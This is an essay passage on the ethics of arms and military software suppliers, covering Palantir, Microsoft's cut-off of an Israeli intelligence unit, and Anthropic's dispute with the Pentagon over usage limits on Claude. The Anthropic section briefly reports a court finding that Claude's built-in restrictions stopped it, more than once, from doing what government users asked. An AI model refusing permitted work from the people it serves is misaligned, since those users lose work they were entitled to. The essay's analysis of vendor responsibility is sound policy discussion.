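Companies can also say that they were only doing ordinary business. After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick, who had donated large sums to the SS. They acquitted the banker Karl Rasche over his loans to SS enterprises, although they found that he knew how the borrowers would use the money, because lending was part of his normal work. Hajdin rejects this distinction and would ask whether the help did more harm than good overall. That seems right, since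 the SS could buy as much with borrowed money as with donations. Hajdin's test also protects companies that supply a country defending itself, even though its soldiers will almost certainly commit some crimes.

### The individual engineer

Most people at these firms never meet a customer's lawyers or sign a contract, but Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, argues that the rules of war still apply to them. Engineers don't decide when to go to war, but they choose their employer, so they should ask whether it arms aggressive governments. They also have some choice over what they build, and should refuse to work on weapons that nobody could use justly, such as biological ones. Loyalty to an employer excuses them no more than following orders excuses a soldier.

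Fichtelberg argues that an engineer who designs a normal weapon isn't to blame if an army uses it against civilians, and that engineers who work on a small component may not know what it is for. An army can use targeting software justly, so by this standard its designers are mostly not to blame. But the exemption makes most sense for engineers whose work ends before the fighting starts. It makes less sense for an engineer who updates the software during a war, after reading about what it did last month.

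Fichtelberg also cites the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who pointed out that we blame people for neglecting common precautions even when someone else deliberately takes advantage. An engineer who knows that some target records are seven years old, but displays them without a date, has neglected a precaution that would have taken very little effort.

The threat of dismissal slightly reduces an engineer's blame, because it makes the contribution less voluntary. The reduction is especially small for software engineers whom other companies would be glad to hire.

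Qureshi defends working at Palantir on different grounds. Qureshi considers some of its work morally neutral, such as serving delivery companies, and some clearly good, such as fighting child abuse or a pandemic. Armies, spy agencies and police forces are grey areas. Qureshi opposed the Iraq war, but thinks that these institutions have to exist, that refusing to deal with any of them is "an abdication of responsibility", and that engineers should decide case by case. Qureshi says that Palantir works with most such organisations unless they are clearly bad, and trusts democracy to improve them. Qureshi also says that its software helped to stop several terrorist attacks, and thinks this is enough to justify the approach.

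This argument has considerable merit. A country under attack needs good engineers, and it would be strange if only people without scruples were willing to help. But Qureshi can't give details of the attacks, still owned shares in the company when writing, and worked mostly on healthcare. And stopping a terrorist attack for one customer doesn't excuse helping another do wrong. Lepora and Goodin accept that supplying the warlord may be the right choice if it feeds starving people, but insist that the aid workers are still contributing to a wrong and should admit it.

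Qureshi admits the defence's main weakness, that it can become "a fully general argument for doing whatever the power structure wants", and proposes judging each case on its merits. That only helps if the firm sometimes decides to refuse work, and Qureshi gives an example. During the first Trump administration, Palantir stopped working with the part of the immigration service that carries out deportations but continued to work with its investigators.

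Democracy is a weaker safeguard in war than at home. American voters can punish a government for how it treats Americans, but the people under an American air strike in Somalia have no vote. An engineer who relies on the democratic process in such cases is relying on American voters to care about a village they will probably never hear of.

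## Should a supplier limit how an army uses its product?

An engineer who thinks a customer is doing wrong can refuse the work or resign. The company may also be able to restrict the product after the customer has started using it.

### What a supplier still controls after delivery

A rifle maker loses control of a rifle on delivery, but a firm that hosts software on its own computers keeps a lot of control, because every customer request passes through them. The firm can record how people use the software, block particular functions or accounts, and shut the whole service down within minutes.

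A supplier's power to limit how an army uses its software depends on where the software runs. If an army installs a copy on its own closed network, the vendor can't see what anyone does with it and can only withhold updates and repairs. Palantir sells software for customers' own networks as well as software it hosts, so its control probably varies a lot from one contract to the next.

Aircraft makers fall somewhere in between. The United States cut off the supply of parts for Iran's 79 F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept some of them flying for decades by stripping others and smuggling parts in. In 2025 some Europeans worried that the United States could disable their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch", but an air force that stopped receiving parts and updates would still lose the use of its F-35s, over months rather than minutes.

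Governments have long attached conditions to arms exports. American law lets foreign buyers use American weapons for purposes such as self-defence and internal security, and forbids them to pass the weapons on without permission. Companies less often set such conditions on their own initiative, and even less often impose them on their own government.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people, but that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

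Microsoft then opened another review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for the ministry, including cyber security, continued.

No rifle maker could have done this, but the case also shows how little a vendor may learn from hosting a customer's data. Microsoft found out about the problem from journalists. Smith said the review relied on the company's own business records and, out of respect for privacy, did not look at the customer's content. That is a good rule for a cloud company, but it means such companies mostly do not use their power to monitor customers.

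The withdrawal may not have helped Palestinians much. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first article, and that sources expected them to go to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft stopped taking part in the surveillance but did not end it. Someone who thinks only results matter will be unimpressed, although moving so much data must have taken the unit some time and money. Anyone who thinks taking part in a wrong matters in itself has more reason to approve.

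### Does the power to stop create a duty to stop?

Being able to prevent a wrong doesn't usually create a strong duty to prevent it, but a vendor also supplies the product used to commit it. Suppose a woman lends her neighbour a car that she can immobilise from her phone, then learns that he is using it for burglaries. If she does nothing, she is still lending him the car. Someone across the street who could also stop him but doesn't is failing to help the victims without helping the burglar.

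A firm that keeps hosting software for a customer is like a lender, because it can withdraw the product if the customer misuses it. A rifle maker has no such power after the sale, so it can't be at fault for failing to use it.

A supplier has good reasons not to act on every suspicion, though. It may know only what it has read in a newspaper. Switching off military software can also kill people, since the screen that shows targets may also show friendly troops and hospitals. So a supplier's duty will usually be to disable one function, as Microsoft did, or to give notice and refuse to renew the contract. Shutting everything down during a battle would be justified only if the customer were doing something so terrible that almost any interruption would be an improvement.

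If a firm's duty to limit how its product is used depends on its power to do so, the firm also has a reason to avoid having that power. A vendor could design its product so that it never sees what customers do, then plead ignorance. Armies have legitimate reasons to want such a design, since it keeps contractors from reading their secrets. But a vendor that agrees to it is in much the same position as the rifle maker, and should do its checking before the sale.

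### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside Maven, tried to set limits by contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither side disputed these facts, which come from the Northern District of California's ruling in the lawsuit that followed, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

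In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company's AI model, Claude, wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do with surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI.

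Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave those that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that the order to contractors had no basis in statute. The designation became formal on 3 March, and the next day Emil Michael, who had written the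 risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind the designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she thought that an open argument over contract terms posed no such risk. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and her ruling didn't oblige it to keep using Claude.

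The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under another law, which covers manipulation of a system by "any person", not only an adversary. Anthropic challenged that exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during a war, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

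By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that had favoured the executive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that Congress had different threats in mind when it passed the law. For now the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands. Lin struck down the similar measure, but the government was expected to appeal, according to Weinger (2026) in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

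The judges seem to have viewed Anthropic's control over Claude differently. The appeals court stressed that the company builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin stressed that the Pentagon's version is a fixed copy, which Anthropic can't see in use, alter or shut down. Both can be true, because a company can shape a model's behaviour through training and have no control over it after delivery. The one refusal that Lin discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial version.

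Anthropic's control over the Pentagon's copy of its model was therefore closer to a rifle maker's control over rifles it has sold than to Microsoft's control over its cloud. Anthropic relied on the Pentagon's promise about how it would use the model, much as a government that exports weapons relies on the buyer's promise.

### The case against vendor limits

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, attacked suppliers' limits on military use at a conference in March 2026. He predicted that if technology companies took away white-collar jobs and also refused to serve the military, the government would nationalise their technology. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, pointed out that Palantir had a stake in the dispute because it would have to rebuild part of its platform if it lost Claude.

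A prediction that the government will seize a company's technology doesn't show that the company is wrong. Karp had made a better argument in a 2019 Washington Post article, after Google withdrew from Project Maven, that elected officials rather than technology executives should decide such questions. Voters can remove a president who misuses an army, but nobody elected Amodei or Karp.

The practical version of the argument is at least as strong, because commanders have to know that their equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to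 get an exception to one of their limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations. But a ship with a minute to respond to a salvo of missiles would not have time for even one phone call.

The problem also gets worse as the number of suppliers grows. If an operation relies on products from ten companies, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting to it, the chance that at least one will object is about 40%.

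In 2022 SpaceX refused a request to extend its Starlink satellite internet to Sevastopol, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. One billionaire thus used the reasoning described in the previous section to deny help to a country under invasion. Other vendors will set limits too, and people who favour vendor limits because they admire Anthropic's may not agree with them.

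The democratic objection is weaker against a company that refuses in advance. An elected government has the authority to decide what its army does, but not necessarily what every company sells. Palantir itself stopped working with the deportation service, as Qureshi described, even though voters had elected a president who promised deportations. If that was legitimate, a company may decline some of an elected government's lawful business. Karp could reply that turning down a customer is different from accepting one and then restricting it. The distinction is fair, but the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits for about two years before it asked the company to drop them.

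### The case for vendor limits

Most people accept that a doctor may refuse to assist at an execution even where executions are legal. Similarly, Anthropic can think that the Pentagon has the final say on autonomous weapons and still not want to supply them. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that does this is refusing to take part rather than vetoing an operation.

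One of Anthropic's limits was based as much on engineering as on ethics. A helicopter maker states a maximum load, and people don't consider that undemocratic. Amodei likewise said that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail. The comparison is imperfect, because a pilot in an emergency can overload the helicopter without asking anyone, and the Pentagon does its own tests on new versions of Claude before approving them. An army may reasonably accept a risk that the manufacturer advises against, but it would be odd to require the manufacturer to agree that the risk is acceptable.

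The other limit rested more on the argument that law lags behind technology. An American agency can buy records of people's movements from companies that collect them through phone apps. These purchases did less damage to privacy when no agency had enough staff to read all the records. An AI system could combine them with other records to describe the daily life of almost anyone. Each step might be lawful because legislators never imagined the combined result, so a limit of "all lawful uses" offers little protection.

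Defenders of the Pentagon can argue that Congress should fix the law, that a company has no special authority to decide what the law should say, and that the Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. But a defence secretary can rewrite a policy without asking anyone, and Congress can take years to act. A company that declines to help in the meantime isn't making law, provided that the government can buy elsewhere.

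A supplier's limit may change very little if rivals will provide whatever it won't. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on classified work around the time Anthropic refused. If no rival can provide the product, the limit does decide what the army may do, and Karp's objection becomes much stronger. The case for limits is best when the government has other suppliers but switching is inconvenient enough to make officials think again.

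The freedom to refuse also means little if the government can ruin a company for using it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, far more than a Pentagon agreement worth at most $200 million. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in asking for a rehearing, argued that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors. It is reasonable for the government to cancel a contract with a supplier who won't accept its terms, but not to drive away the supplier's other customers, and the democratic argument gives no reason to allow that.

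### When the government breaks the law

Karp's argument for deferring to elected officials does not work if a government customer breaks the law, because voters elect officials to govern within the law. The Pentagon's demand covers only lawful uses, so a supplier that accepted it would still have grounds to object to an illegal one.

The Pentagon's lawyers decide what is lawful, usually in secret, and governments rarely admit to breaking the law. A supplier that can't see how an army uses its product therefore can't check whether that use is lawful. Nor can it simply trust the customer, since Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had acted illegally towards Anthropic while insisting that it only wanted to do lawful things. But two appeals judges found a closely related measure lawful. If judges who have the documents can disagree, a company guessing from news reports will sometimes misjudge what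 is lawful.

Contractual limits don't work much better. A government that ignores the law will probably ignore its contracts too, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own limits. Microsoft could enforce its terms because it hosted the service, but that kind of control worries commanders, since it could also stop a lawful army from using the software in battle.

Limits can also fail to cover the worst things a customer does. In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic didn't know whether Claude had played any part in the strike on the school in Minab, but that such a use would not have crossed either of its red lines. That seems correct, because if people approved the strike using an old record, it was neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous warfare. A supplier worried about such strikes would need a different kind of condition, such as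 requiring the army to check how old its records are and to investigate civilian deaths.

It would help if the army and the supplier settled as much as possible before a war. Their contract could state a few narrow limits, rule out any need to call the supplier for permission during combat, and give the supplier the right to leave after a fixed notice period. Someone independent of both parties with access to secret records, such as an inspector general, could investigate suspected breaches. Commanders would then know what they were buying, and the supplier would have a better source than newspapers for learning whether the army had kept to the limits.

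None of this would work if the government had also corrupted its inspectors and courts. The supplier would then have to stop helping, and a firm that hosts the army's software could do so the same day.

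## Does the way these firms grow and win contracts do harm of its own?

Critics of Palantir object to how the company raised its money, keeps its customers, gains influence in Washington and uses wars as advertising. These objections set software firms apart only if they apply less to conventional arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, the Pentagon's biggest supplier, which also has investors to please and contracts to keep.

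### Venture capital and the pressure to grow

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025) that the way investors finance new defence firms is changing how armies behave. The paper starts with venture capital funds, which collect money from pension funds, insurers and rich individuals, buy stakes in young companies and aim to sell them within 10 to 12 years. Most of these companies disappoint. About 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, so a few successes have to pay for everything else.

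Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies and wants to triple its $200 million in ten years. If one company produces 60% of the return, the fund's stake in it has to grow from $10 million to $360 million, or about 43% a year. Nobody knows in advance which company it will be, so the fund has a reason to push all 20 to grow that fast.

Schwarz argues that this pressure rewards firms for overpromising and for tolerating mistakes. A young company's valuation rests on what investors expect, so an exaggerated claim can raise it long before anyone can check the claim. If the product fails, the fund can't lose more than its $10 million. But if the product helps an army find targets, its failure may also harm civilians, who have no stake in the company's success.

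According to the same argument, investors set out to change the Pentagon because its slow contracts had kept them out of defence. A contract typically took 18 to 24 months to finalise, longer than a start-up looking for its next round of funding can wait. In 2023, 13 companies, including Palantir, Anduril and several venture capital firms, urged the defence secretary to modernise the department and align it better with capital markets. More than 50 former Pentagon officials have gone to work for venture capital firms. The Pentagon now makes more use of "other transaction" agreements, which skip the normal purchasing rules and come with less oversight. Its 2022 guide to prototypes recommends failing fast and cheaply. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2024 that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", though she made an exception for the law and the Constitution.

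These examples show that the Pentagon has adopted Silicon Valley's vocabulary and some of its purchasing habits. They don't show that it now accepts more civilian deaths, or that investors caused the change. The war in Ukraine and the rivalry with China gave generals their own reasons to buy faster, and "other transaction" agreements are decades older than the current boom. Failing fast is sensible for a prototype on a test range but would be terrible for a targeting system in use, and Schwarz is right to worry that people who talk this way may stop noticing the difference.

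The argument fits Palantir's past better than its present. Venture capital supported the company until it listed its shares in 2020, when Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, held a stake worth $1.4 billion. Palantir has made an annual profit since 2023, so it no longer has to impress investors every 12 to 18 months to survive. It is still under pressure to grow, because its revenue should almost double in 2026 and shareholders expect rapid growth to continue. But admitting that a product isn't ready is less likely to put a profitable company out of business than a start-up that is about to run out of cash.

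Anduril and the drone maker Shield AI fit the argument much better, and both make hardware. The objection is therefore about young firms that depend on venture capital, whatever they sell.

Older arms makers overpromise too, but for a different reason. A company that wins a big programme with an optimistic estimate can often keep it for decades. Lockheed's F-35 is years behind schedule. The Pentagon wants to raise spending on buying Conventional Prompt Strike, Lockheed's hypersonic missile for the Navy, from nothing to $750 million. Yet its own testing office had too little data to judge whether the missile works, according to *$1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget Benefits Top Contractors* by POGO, a group that monitors government spending. Tests from 2022 to 2024 hadn't used realistic targets.

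Schwarz's most alarming suggestion is that war, or at least the expectation of it, is the best way to make a defence company grow fast. This is true of the whole industry. Fortune (2026) described the extra spending on the Iran war as a windfall for defence contractors, and most of the missiles that need replacing come from conventional arms makers.

### The cost of leaving a platform

A customer is subject to *lock-in* when replacing a supplier would take more money or effort than it is worth, even if a better or cheaper one is available. Data platforms are prone to this because much of their value comes from work done after the purchase, when engineers integrate the data and officers build their daily routines around the platform. An army that switched to another supplier would have to redo all of this work, even if it owned every record in the system.

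Suppose an army pays $100 million a year for its platform, and a rival offers an equally good one for $70 million. Staying for five years costs $500 million. Switching costs about $550 million, made up of $350 million in fees to the rival, $100 million to keep the old system running for a year during the changeover, and perhaps $100 million for new connections and retraining. The army therefore stays, and its supplier can go on charging over 40% more than the rival.

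US Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave Palantir a $30 million contract, without competing bids, to build a new system called ImmigrationOS. The agency said that no other company could produce a prototype soon enough, because Palantir's software was already in place and connected to other systems, according to EconoTimes' *Jon Tester Says He Has Palantir Advisory Deal* (2026). It may well have been right about the delay, but if so, its earlier purchases from Palantir had become the reason for the next one.

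The Maven Smart System could end up in the same position on a much larger scale. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that on 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make it a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget plans, so its managers don't have to look for money each year. Feinberg wrote that the change would provide "stable funding and resourcing". The combatant commands, the regional and functional headquarters that run American operations, were all already using the system. Quiver Quantitative's *Trump Praises Palantir as Iran War Highlights $1.3B Pentagon AI Contract* puts the contract's ceiling at about $1.3 billion, up from $480 million in 2024.

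The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* said that the memo "locks in" long-term use of Palantir's technology. That is slightly too strong, because Congress still votes on the money every year and has ended many programs of record, and a contract ceiling limits what the Pentagon may spend without committing it to spend that much. The 100,000 users are better evidence of lock-in, because a new system would mean retraining them.

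The Pentagon removed Claude from Maven in about seven months, so it can replace some parts of the system quickly. But Claude was a component inside Palantir's platform. Nobody has yet tried to replace the platform itself, so the cost of doing so is unknown.

Palantir spent seven years trying to sell its software to Swiss federal agencies and the Swiss army, which rejected it at least nine times, according to an investigation by the Swiss magazine Republik and the research collective WAV. TechRepublic's *UK Government Urged to Review Palantir Contracts After Swiss Security Report* (2025) gave the main reasons as fears about access to data and damage to reputation. A Swiss army report warned that American government bodies, including intelligence services, could gain access to military data shared with Palantir. The company went to court to make Republik publish its reply and lost, and the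 case drew more attention to the articles, Swissinfo reported.

The Swiss refusals show that a government can say no, but the main Swiss worry was about which country's laws the supplier answers to. An American firm with cheap, easily replaceable software would have raised the same worry, which didn't stop Switzerland from ordering 36 American F-35s in 2022. In 2025 the United States told the Swiss government that the aircraft would cost up to $1.3 billion more than the price it had understood to be fixed. A country that buys the F-35 depends on Lockheed and the American government for as long as it flies the aircraft, so at least on price it is hard to call Palantir's customers more dependent.

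Palantir's reach inside an army may be wider, though. If Lockheed raises its prices, an air force can buy fewer F-35s and use other aircraft more. A platform such as Maven takes in data from other companies' drones, radars and satellites, so commanders may need it to use that equipment well. In the document it published before listing its shares, Palantir said it was working towards becoming "the central operating system for all US defense programs". Lockheed's Aegis has a similar role, but only aboard a warship.

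Lock-in wastes public money and makes it harder for a customer to punish a supplier for bad work. If the supplier can also switch the software off, the customer has even more reason to avoid a quarrel. Palantir depends on its customers too, to some extent, since the American government provides about 40% of its revenue. But if Palantir lost Maven, it could survive on its commercial customers, while commanders who had forgotten how to work without Maven would be in more trouble. Of the complaints about the business model, lock-in is the one that is most plausibly worse for software than for conventional arms, though only in degree. The size of the difference will stay unclear until a large customer tries to leave.

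### Lobbyists and former officials

Palantir has built up its influence in Washington quickly. Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures, reported that the company spent $2.08 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, against $1.64 million a year earlier. Lockheed spends more in total, but Palantir spends more for its size:

| | Palantir | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying, July to September 2025 | $1.23 million | $4.14 million |
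| Lobbying, January to March 2026 | $1.98 million | over $4.7 million |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.48 billion | $75.05 billion |
| Lobbying in July to September 2025 per $1 million of annual revenue | about $275 | about $55 |

Palantir spent about five times as much on lobbying as Lockheed, relative to revenue. This ratio probably makes Palantir look worse than it is, because even a company with small sales needs a certain number of lobbyists to follow a defence bill. The total matters to Congress, and the older firms spend far more in total. Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop Grumman have together spent over $1 billion on lobbying since 1998, according to POGO.

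Hiring former officials is just as common on both sides. Axios' *Palantir hires China hawk Mike Gallagher* (2024) reported that Palantir had put a recent Republican congressman in charge of its defence business. When Democrats looked likely to gain power, the company recruited Mark Begich, a former Democratic senator, and a former chief of staff to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House (Shaw, *Palantir Goes on a Democratic Lobbyist Hiring Spree*, 2026). Days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Jon Tester, another former Democratic senator, confirmed that he had an advisory agreement with Palantir, which he described as "not lobbying". He expects to concentrate on government services. Senator Ron Wyden's office plans to seek more information about Palantir's immigration work in the new Congress, and may try to compel an answer.

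Tester's new job may be proper, but its timing makes it hard to believe that the company wanted him only for his knowledge of government services. A firm under investigation benefits from having an adviser whom the investigators will talk to.

Arms makers have hired people like Tester for decades. *Profits of War*, from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, gives the example of Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator who lobbied for Northrop Grumman and later co-chaired a commission on nuclear strategy. The commission set out scenarios for a major build-up of nuclear forces, and Northrop is the lead company on the new American nuclear missile and bomber. Former staff of the congressional defence committees lobby for Lockheed. Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Donald Trump's first term, had been Raytheon's top lobbyist, and Lloyd Austin, Joe Biden's defence secretary,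 had sat on its board.

Donations to outside organisations follow the same pattern. The Quincy Institute found that Northrop gave $5.6 million to leading American think tanks between 2019 and 2023, and Lockheed gave $2.6 million. Palantir has given more than $5 million since 2023 to the foundation that runs Ronald Reagan's presidential library and also tries to shape defence policy, according to Moore (2025) in *Palantir Gives Millions to Reagan Library as Its Defense Contracts Skyrocket*. Palantir and Lockheed have both donated to Trump's new White House ballroom.

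Palantir has unusually good connections to the present administration. Thiel was a mentor to Vice President JD Vance, and several people from the company have taken government jobs. The Tech Transparency Project nevertheless concluded in *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) that Palantir relies heavily on "a more traditional corporate playbook". That seems right, and it does not reflect well on either kind of firm.

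Firms' political influence is better judged by the spending it leads to. Byrne complained that arms makers lead governments to spend money on things the country doesn't need, and the record of this is clearer for the older firms. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024), Northrop secured a provision in an annual defence law allowing the Pentagon to compensate contractors for inflation. The Pentagon now wants $1.7 billion more for a new battleship that a former Air Force secretary calls "a waste of money", and Huntington Ingalls, the shipbuilder that expects to build it, has been lobbying for it. Palantir may have won contracts it didn't deserve, but nobody has shown that it has done anything on this scale.

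### Founders with votes and opinions

Palantir differs more clearly from Lockheed in who controls it. Karp, Thiel and their co-founder Stephen Cohen have special shares that let them together cast just under half of all votes, as long as they keep a minimum stake. Lockheed's shareholders get one vote per share, and large investment funds own much of the company.

If Palantir signs a contract that shareholders other than its founders find abhorrent, they have almost no chance of stopping it. But the founders' control could also do good, since they could turn down a profitable contract on moral grounds without worrying that shareholders would replace them. How much this control matters depends on the founders' judgement.

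In April 2026 Palantir gave the public a clear view of that judgement by posting a 22-point programme on X, drawn from *The Technological Republic*, a book by Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. According to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company argued that Silicon Valley owes the United States a "moral debt" and should build AI weapons because America's enemies will do so anyway. It also said that the country should consider giving up its all-volunteer army so that everyone shares the risk of war, and that some cultures have proved "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful".

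This understandably alarms people, particularly those who live where armies use Palantir's software, but there is no sign that Karp's views on culture affect how the software ranks anything. In some ways, an open manifesto is better than the arms industry's usual methods. Its readers know which company it comes from and can discount the call for AI weapons accordingly, whereas readers of a think-tank report on the need for new missiles may not realise that a missile maker helped to pay for it.

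Arms makers have combined family control with politics before. The Dassault family controls the company that makes France's Rafale fighter. Serge Dassault, who led the family's business group, sat in the French Senate while the group owned the newspaper Le Figaro. Founders with voting power and strong opinions are unusual among today's large American arms makers, but this kind of personal control isn't specific to software firms.

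### War as a showroom

Schwarz (2026), in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, describes how investors profit from the use of Ukraine as a testing ground for new weapons. Ukrainian soldiers earn points, such as 40 for destroying a tank or about a dozen for killing a Russian soldier, and exchange them for weapons on an online marketplace called Brave1. Another scheme, Darkstar, introduces start-ups to units at the front so that they can test their weapons in battle. A successful test raises a company's valuation. Schwarz points out that the soldiers need the weapons but want the war to end, while the investors depend on the war for their returns.

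An army fighting an invasion may reasonably accept equipment that isn't finished. Doctors sometimes give experimental drugs to patients who have no better option, and people don't usually object if the patient agrees, the doctor is trying to help and someone records the results, including the bad ones. Ukraine's use of new weapons can meet similar conditions. Its government invites the companies in, and its soldiers would be worse off without them. The early trials of Maven in Somalia meet them much less well, because Somali villagers had no say and the American military has published very little about what went wrong.

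Conventional arms makers have also long used wars as advertising. During the Gulf War in 1991, President George H.W. Bush told workers at the factory that made Patriot missiles that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi missiles it engaged. The Army later reduced its estimate, and government auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Patriot has since improved a great deal. Legis1 linked its success against Russian hypersonic weapons in Ukraine to new orders from Spain and Romania, though Russia's growing aggression would have given both countries reason to buy it anyway.

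Trump has done something similar for Palantir, saying during the Iran war that the company had proved its warfighting capabilities. But claims about targeting software are harder to check than claims about interceptors. People notice when an interceptor fails because a missile lands on a city, but if software helps an army hit 13,000 targets, outsiders can't tell how many of them it identified correctly. The customer knows, but it is also the one praising the product.

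Software firms may also gain more from each war than conventional arms makers do. Vendors can improve a vision model with pictures from the places where armies use it, and may be able to sell the improved model to their next customer. Missile makers also study how their products perform in combat, but they can't update the missiles already in a warehouse as easily. If an early version of a model mistakes a farmer's van for a military vehicle, the vendor may use the mistake to improve the model, while the farmer gets nothing. That is a reason to demand that vendors and armies publish their errors as readily as their successes, especially for software, whose errors are easier to hide.

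### Are the newcomers better value?

Supporters of the new firms reply that the alternative is an expensive oligopoly. Between 2020 and 2024 five companies received $771 billion in Pentagon contracts, about a third of the total, and some of their weapons were late, over budget or both. POGO reports that each THAAD interceptor, a Lockheed missile, costs between $12 million and $15.5 million, while the Iranian drones and missiles that it and similar systems shoot down cost an estimated $20,000 to $50,000 each. An army can't go on paying hundreds of times as much as its enemy for each shot. An essay on Anduril's website argues that the established companies employ patriots but lack the software skills and the business model to build what the military needs now.

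Palantir had to sue to get into this market. In 2016 the US Army sought a company to develop a new version of its intelligence system, and Palantir argued that the terms shut out its existing product. A judge ruled for Palantir because the law requires agencies to consider commercial products before they pay for new ones. Palantir later won the $823 million contract. Schwarz describes this as using litigation to force open the defence market. But the Army had broken a law meant to save public money, and a company that makes the government follow such a law seems to be helping taxpayers.

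If a cell of 20 people using Maven can do the work of 2,000, and each person costs $150,000 a year, one headquarters would save almost $300 million a year. Maven's five-year contract has a ceiling of $1.3 billion, or about $260 million a year for all American commands combined. This comparison is generous to Palantir because it relies on exercises and assumes that the other 1,980 people leave the payroll instead of moving to other jobs. Even so, it makes it harder to argue that Maven is a waste of money.

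It is less clear that the new firms have made defence cheaper overall. Pentagon contract spending rose to a record $521 billion in the 2025 financial year while the biggest companies became more dominant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026). Rachel Hoff, policy director of the Ronald Reagan Institute, calculated that 15 defence technology firms receive less than 1% of contract dollars. She concludes that over 99% still go to large incumbents, but some of that money could go to other firms. Her institute also belongs to a foundation that Palantir has supported generously. Still, both sources suggest that the newcomers have displaced little of the incumbents' business so far. If the budget grows to pay for both, taxpayers get some useful software but no savings. The anthropologist Roberto González, cited by the Quincy Institute,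 also expects the start-up model to produce expensive products that fail in real conditions.

Lower prices also let an oppressive government buy more weapons, as Christensen noted. More importantly, the competition defence doesn't answer the lock-in objection, because a company can enter the market by replacing a wasteful supplier and then become just as hard to replace. Thiel has been open about this ambition. In *Zero to One*, written with Blake Masters, he tells founders that if "you're 10x better, you escape competition".

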